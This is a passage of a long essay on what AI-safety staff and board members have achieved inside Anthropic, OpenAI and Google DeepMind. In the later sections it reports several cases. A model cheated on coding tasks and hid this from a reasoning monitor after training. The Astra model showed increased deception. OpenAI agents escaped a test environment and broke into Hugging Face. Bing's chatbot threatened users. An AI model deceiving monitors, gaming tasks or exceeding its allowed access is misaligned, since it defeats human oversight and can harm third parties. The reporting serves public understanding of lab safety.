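There was also a doubt about the job itself, since better instructions may not help much if the main danger is that an AI will ignore them. Carlsmith took this seriously, but replied that an AI might also do terrible things while following badly written instructions, and that the boundary between obeying and disobeying could be unclear.

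One reader said Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The critic is right that Carlsmith's case against the industry is more definite than his case for joining it. But campaigning for a treaty and working at a lab require different skills, and Carlsmith believed he was unusually well suited to the job at Anthropic. He also thought some developers would carry on whatever Anthropic did, so the company's withdrawal alone would not end the race.

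Others worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, leaving fewer to criticise it or work in government. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real drawback but still joined.

### Pay, colleagues and judgement

Lab employees usually receive shares as well as a salary, often on terms that reward them for staying. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, July 2026) reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. An employee with that much at stake may find it hard to conclude that the company should stop.

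A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares. The reader argued that someone whose work might lead them to conclude that further training is unsafe shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his life so that he could afford to leave and to have the shares lose their value, but he acknowledged that some risk of bias would remain. He may still want the money even though he won't need it, so turning down the shares would have removed more of the conflict of interest.

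Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that lab employees may come to worry less about AI risks because their colleagues worry less. The organisation thought a complete reversal was unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the dangers. Carlsmith had published many of his views before he joined Anthropic, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. But he refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might persuade him with good arguments. That is reasonable, although neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether good arguments or daily contact with colleagues had changed his mind. Outsiders can at least compare what he says later with his earlier writing.

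### What employees can say

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. It ended the practice after a public outcry, but for years before that, outsiders could infer very little about former employees' views from their silence.

Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that no longer being able to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

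Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, disagreed online about how much restraint is acceptable. Nanda said that large companies decide which employees may speak to the media and that press offices often ask for the right to edit podcasts, which he considered normal. Interviews were a small part of his work, and he feared that public outbursts would lead executives to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

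Soares was more worried about the audience, who may hear a cheerful discussion of alignment research and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. He wanted researchers who think the race should stop to say so briefly whenever they speak, and to resign publicly if their employer won't allow it. A former OpenAI researcher agreed, recalling that he had been vaguely afraid to speak out there even when leaving would have been no great loss.

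Nanda's position depends on how much influence he gains by being discreet, and outsiders can check little of that influence because it is private. Soares's request for one honest sentence seems modest, but an employee who says that sentence too often may lose permission to speak publicly at all.

Safety researchers can also make a company look safer than it is. Soares thought that if they all resigned in protest, politicians would notice how bad the situation was. Nanda doubted it, because a company could relabel other work, such as training a chatbot to flatter its users less, as alignment. Carlsmith published his reservations partly so that nobody would mistake his job at Anthropic for an endorsement. People who read his long essay will understand that, but a customer or minister may only hear that another well-known critic has joined the company.

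### Research that improves the product

Some safety research also helps sales. 80,000 Hours cites training models on human preferences, which has arguably sped up the whole field. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a company can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving its product. Studies of how a model works internally may show engineers how to build a more efficient one.

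80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it admits that experts disagree about which research does so. It adds that faster progress now may not be entirely bad, because if development slows while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, a later burst of progress could be quicker and leave people less time to adapt. This is possible, but people could use the same argument to justify almost any work on more powerful models. 80,000 Hours also gives a stricter rule of thumb that is easier to apply, advising against jobs whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI.

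Under that rule, a safety researcher doesn't have to avoid everything that might help sales. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have paid for the same work even if it didn't care about safety. If so, someone on the product team would probably have done it anyway.

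## What did seats on OpenAI's board achieve?

The AI-risk community also had people on OpenAI's board, one or two at any time between 2017 and 2023. In November 2023, two of them helped dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within five days, and they lost their seats.

### Thirty million dollars and a seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy described a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for.

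Open Philanthropy thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only worked on the risks. As a partner, Open Philanthropy could encourage alignment research there, help to make the subject respectable and be better prepared for whatever happened. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI's office about once a week. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

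The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs led the field. Two of those advisers therefore had an interest in the answer.

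Hoffman (2017), an early critic, thought OpenAI had gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy had. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its gain was the approval of a respected funder of safety work. But the money probably did matter to OpenAI. By comparison, Musk, its best-known donor, gave $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

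Open Philanthropy sensibly chose to judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. It planned a thorough review after three years, but no detailed answer is public. According to one second-hand account, a colleague of Karnofsky's said that the board seat had brought improvements but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

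Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with Patel recorded before the events of November 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, and that the grant had bought a say in OpenAI's early decisions as well as supporting its research.

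Someone who had reread correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky later argued that the grant hadn't sped up AI at all, because OpenAI already existed and, without the $30 million, would probably have sought investors and set up its for-profit company sooner. A critic replied that frontier research is a gamble, and that more money pays for more attempts at the breakthrough that attracts the next investor. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody can test what would have happened without the grant.

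### What the directors could do on paper

A charity has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that its directors must therefore be faithful to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said that one of their main tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that they may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

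In April 2018, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI set out its mission in a charter: to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

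This commitment directly addressed race dynamics, since a lab that joins its rival no longer has a reason to cut corners. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and no rival had an enforceable contract.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Investors accepted that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

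The law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argued in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* that news coverage of Altman's dismissal had focused on the wrong actor, because OpenAI was a group of entities built to serve a charity's purposes. They were right about the law, but in practice the board needed other people's cooperation to use almost any of its powers.

| What the board could do | Whose cooperation it needed |
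|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Staff willing to work for a successor |
| Halt work on AGI | Engineers who could continue the work elsewhere |
| Put the mission before profit | Investors willing to pay for the next model |
| Declare that OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence didn't cover | Managers who would give it accurate information, and Microsoft, which supplied the computers |
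| Stop competing and assist a safer rival | The rival, as well as OpenAI's own staff and investors |

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and invested another $10 billion in 2023. Many of the staff owned a stake in the company, and in autumn 2023 they were waiting to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Weeks before the dismissal, a journalist asked one of the directors, Helen Toner, on stage whether she would really halt OpenAI's work on AGI if she had to. He recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that she avoided the question, though he admitted he had worded it badly.

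### The case against Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic. The personal ties that had made the partnership easy were now a conflict of interest. Toner joined the board that year. She had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy before moving to Georgetown University's technology policy centre. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with links to effective altruism, had been a director since November 2018.

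Two directors could do little on a board of nine. Three others left in 2023 and the board did not replace them. The remaining six were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

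The directors who voted against Altman later described several incidents. Toner gave her account in a 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists others:

- The board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.
- Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved one.
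- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- He personally owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund, which surprised the directors. He said that he did not benefit from it.
- In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board.

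McCauley testified to the same general complaint, saying that the directors doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them.

Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email, and only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he heard of them. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her stories with several of the other people they concerned. When asked about this under oath, he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

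Landau-Taylor suggests that Toner may have instigated the dismissal, which would make it a plot by effective altruists. Sutskever's testimony counts against this. He testified that he had wanted Altman gone long before the memo, and that it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him for the evidence. He was also hardly Toner's ally, since he thought her paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her.

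### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document using exhibits from Musk's lawsuit.

They announced the decision on Friday, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft first responded calmly, telling reporters that it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to Fortune (2023).

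Over the weekend the directors lost control of events. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the charity existed to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that. But her answer was unlikely to win over people whose work and savings depended on the company.

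The directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about it and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied arranging the call and disputed his memory of the others' support. The talks ended almost immediately. The plan somewhat resembled the charter's promise to assist a safer rival, but OpenAI had the stronger model at the time, so Anthropic was not about to reach AGI first.

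By Sunday the directors had also lost Murati's support. They had expected her to defend the decision to fire Altman, which her own complaints had helped bring about, but she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could make it look legitimate. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. D'Angelo had tried to get the directors to agree on a compromise, but Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work.

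Nadella then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Within days, more than 750 of roughly 770 employees had signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

Nadella's offer removed most of the risk from the threat, since the signatories could keep their colleagues, their work and perhaps the value of their shares. Some signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a court report reposted by Sarkariforms. Signatures like hers show how little the board had explained itself, even to the employees most likely to agree with it.

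The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but gave up his seat on the board. Brockman, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley also left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* names the new directors as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer.

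### Safety, candour or bad execution?

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

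The directors who commissioned this review got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the evidence. But the review's main finding matches his critics' accounts. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board, and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". No witness has described a model that the directors wanted to stop and Altman wanted to release.

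Some of the alleged falsehoods, however, were about safety reviews. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review and had told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer, an expert witness hired by the lawyers, assumed that this was true and said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever's memo covers the same episode, but he relied on Murati for his account and testified that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

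The dispute is therefore best understood as a dispute about candour. Part-time directors can't judge how safe a company's products are if they can't trust what its chief executive tells them, whatever they think of AI risk. Four people who worked closely with Altman have accused him of deceiving colleagues or the board. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), for example, Murati describes him telling one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". The four accounts are not fully independent, however, because much of what the directors knew came from Murati.

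The directors also carried out the dismissal badly. They gave the public one vague sentence of explanation, had no permanent successor ready and had not secured Murati's support. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The directors kept their plans secret because they believed Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he had any warning, but this left nobody else ready to defend them. They might have kept a good part of the staff if they had issued a detailed public statement and had Murati's support. Microsoft would still have had money, computers and a licence to the technology, and employees would still have wanted their share sale to go ahead. Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but probably not to better than even.

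### What survived the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under the plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

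The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors hold the rest. The cap on profits is gone. In return for not opposing the change, the two attorneys general secured several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
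- A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model.
- The chair of that committee may observe meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people with no seat on the company's board.

Some of these terms are clearer than any the directors had in 2023. The committee can, for instance, hold back a dangerous model without dismissing the chief executive and provoking a revolt. But when the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors are unlikely to overrule the board they supervise.

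Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up valuable rights without properly working out what it was getting in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said it could have had more. Neither addressed control, which matters more than money to a charity that is supposed to restrain the company.

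Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt to undo all this. He sued Altman, Brockman, the foundation and Microsoft. If he had won, the court could have made OpenAI return to its nonprofit form, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

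The jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge saw little prospect of success, because the jury had decided a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding, Fortune reported. The trial put much of the evidence about November 2023 on the public record.

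### How the seats score on the four tests

Nobody has identified a launch, a contract or a customer that OpenAI gave up because Karnofsky, Toner or McCauley asked it to. OpenAI would have lost a great deal if the board's dismissal of Altman had stood. Instead, he had to accept an investigation and was off the board for less than four months. Judged by what OpenAI gave up, the seats achieved very little that outsiders can see.

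Sutskever needed Toner's and McCauley's votes, so without them the board would probably not have dismissed Altman in November 2023. But the attempt to remove him may have reduced support for safety. Campbell told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. If Toner and McCauley had kept their seats, they would have been on the board during the [disputes that drove many safety researchers out in 2024](What have safety staff achieved inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind?), though they would still have had to rely on Altman for information.

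Karnofsky may have had more effect, since he was on the board when OpenAI wrote its charter and designed the capped-profit company. If he helped make the mission legally binding on that company, he gave the attorneys general a stronger position years later. That would be the most valuable result of the $30 million, but no public document shows what he contributed. OpenAI was already a charity when he arrived, so the attorneys general would have had some authority over it anyway.

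The community's place on the board lasted less than seven years. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, mainly because state officials insisted on it, but its control is weaker and the profit cap is gone. OpenAI has never acted on its promise to stop competing with a safer rival.

The design has not spread either. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic answers to a charity's board, and Anthropic's founders instead set up a trust to choose some of its directors. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. One mishandled dismissal is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but it is better evidence about OpenAI, where the directors had clear legal authority and Microsoft and the staff still overturned their decision in less than a week.

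## What have safety staff achieved inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Safety researchers at the labs worked with the models every day and could object before a release, though they had none of the formal power of OpenAI's directors. Since 2019 they have delayed several OpenAI models and changed the behavior of many others. They were much less successful when their work competed with new products for computing power.

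### Delays and changes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more fluent text than earlier language models. The company withheld the full version because its staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

The staged release therefore delayed the model by nine months, without altering it. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no products yet, though some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. The delay didn't fully keep the model from the public, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which doesn't show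 whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary. OpenAI didn't publish another large language model for download until August 2025, but by then it also had a commercial reason to keep models on its own servers, where it could charge for access.

GPT-4 is better evidence of staff influence. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, released it in March 2023 and said it had spent six months making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at doing so. By OpenAI's measurements, the released model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

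The work done in these months delayed and changed a product that OpenAI could have sold, but it also made GPT-4 more accurate, so the company would probably have done some of it anyway. Microsoft had already put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release, and the chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him.

Testers had less time to evaluate later models. They had about a week for GPT-4o in May 2024, and The Washington Post reported that staff received invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. By April 2025, some testers had only days, according to the Financial Times.

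OpenAI had meanwhile adopted a Preparedness Framework, its version of a responsible scaling policy, in December 2023. Staff would rate each model from low to critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion as one of these dangers. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements, which were meant to withstand competitive pressure, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

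The framework has still affected products. In 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model would reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks. It moved some testing into more isolated environments and considered stricter limits on who could use the model's strongest abilities, according to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

The largest known sacrifice came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI gave up a flagship product, so this passes the cost test. How much the safety staff contributed is less clear. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and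 OpenAI had since paused some of its training. Managers may have needed little persuading after that, but someone still had to run the tests before they could act on the results.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its researchers defined "critical capability levels", such as the point at which a model could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and planned tests to give warning before a model reached one. In August 2025 the model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off such a warning, and Google released it with additional safeguards. The framework therefore changed a product, but nobody has identified a release that it delayed. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but there is no public evidence that safety tests contributed to the delay.

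Safety research has probably altered products more than either framework. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed training from human feedback in 2017, and the technique later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A newer line of research, on monitoring models' reasoning, has less commercial value. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a second model could read this reasoning and often catch the first one cheating on programming tasks. When they trained the first model not to think about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They advised developers to avoid strong training of this kind so that people can still learn from a model's reasoning, even though that reasoning may look bad.

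### The promise of a fifth

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

Nobody defined how OpenAI would calculate that share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth. The share was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later, 5 units a year would have been less than 2 percent of the larger total.

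About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. Its computing power came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed quarterly. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

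The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Once it closed the team, it could no longer argue that it had three years left to keep its promise.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With the best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model but below its own full ability. The result was useful, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of chips had prevented more ambitious work.

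Sutskever never returned to work after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five sources said that access to chips then got worse, while another said it had been bad from the beginning. They described Sutskever as the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power. The safety staff therefore seem to have lost their most powerful colleague, as well as their allies on the board, as a result of the failed dismissal.

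OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned that week. On 17 May Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said they would put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

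Transformer credits safety researchers with winning a significant share of computing power, but OpenAI only promised its safety team that share, and the team lasted less than a year. The announcement helped the company recruit and look responsible, while delivering the computing power would have taken chips from its products.

### The teams that came after

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then.

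| Team | Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of systems smarter than people | Disbanded in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Disbanded in early 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Safety of current models | Placed under the research division in July 2026 |
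| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. All seven Mission Alignment employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left in July 2026 after almost nine years. He thought it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

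In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff elsewhere. A spokesperson replied that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that the work continues under several people, so the dispute is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

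A decent argument for such changes is that researchers who work beside the builders of a model can catch problems earlier, while a separate safety group may see the model only after the builders have made the important decisions. But these researchers may find it harder to oppose a launch if they report to the people responsible for it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He saw this as a reason for closer coordination, but it is also a reason to want someone with the authority to slow things down.

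### Who left, and how many

Press reports name at least 24 people who left OpenAI between April 2024 and October 2026 after working on safety, alignment or ethics, at least 17 of them in 2024. Fortune (2024) listed eight, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after Sutskever and Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, estimated that August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained.

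Five of the 24 were dismissed. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. The other three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs around the start of October 2026.

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 appeal, written with researchers from several labs, to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. Both objected to a new design in the Astra models that made such inspection harder. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

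OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to a later Wall Street Journal account, summarised in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, the company believed that Korbak and Balesni had used disappearing messages to pass information to Ryan Greenblatt, by then at METR, and that Greenblatt had given it to a news site. Greenblatt denied both claims. Wang was dismissed for reading an executive's email, apparently by accident. Without seeing OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a leak or criticism.

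The total of 24 is a minimum, because most employees leave quietly. It is also hard to tell how unusual the departures were, because nobody has published the turnover rate for OpenAI's safety staff or compared it with the rate in other departments. Some people left for reasons other than safety. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems, helped to found a start-up. Leike and Schulman gave up on OpenAI but went to work at another lab, Anthropic.

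Google DeepMind has had no known wave of safety resignations on this scale. Its leaders reported that its AGI safety team grew by more than a third in 2023 and again in 2024.

### Silence as a condition of pay

Until May 2024, OpenAI kept former employees quiet with agreements that put their pay at stake. Much of that pay was equity, a claim on the company's future profits that vested, or became theirs, as they stayed. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreements banned criticism for life, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

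Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He then spoke to Piper, who published the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. In two cases she later reviewed, OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to decide.

Altman apologised the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, which said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then obtained company documents with such terms that Altman and other executives had signed. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but he led the company that threatened people with it, and the threat worked whether or not OpenAI carried it out.

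Within a week OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

This is one of the clearest victories any safety employee has won at a lab. OpenAI gave up a powerful way of controlling criticism, and nothing suggests it planned to before Kokotajlo and Piper pressured it. The change seems to have lasted, since the researchers dismissed in October 2026 publicly attacked the company within days. It also spread in part to Anthropic, which acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

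### Alex Turner and the Pentagon

DeepMind's safety staff could strengthen the rules on dangerous capabilities while Google was loosening its rules on who could use its AI and for what. Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles without those bans. DeepMind published a more detailed version of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day.

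The change mattered a year later, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from agreeing, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

Turner began in January 2026 by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that month. When the Pentagon's demands became known, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a system of oversight. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff. Junior employees reviewed it, but the senior staff never answered Turner.

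Turner put more hope in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought the company needed to keep him. Dean and Hassabis had both pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. At Turner's urging, Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner also had lunch with Dean, hoping Dean would threaten to leave if Google signed.

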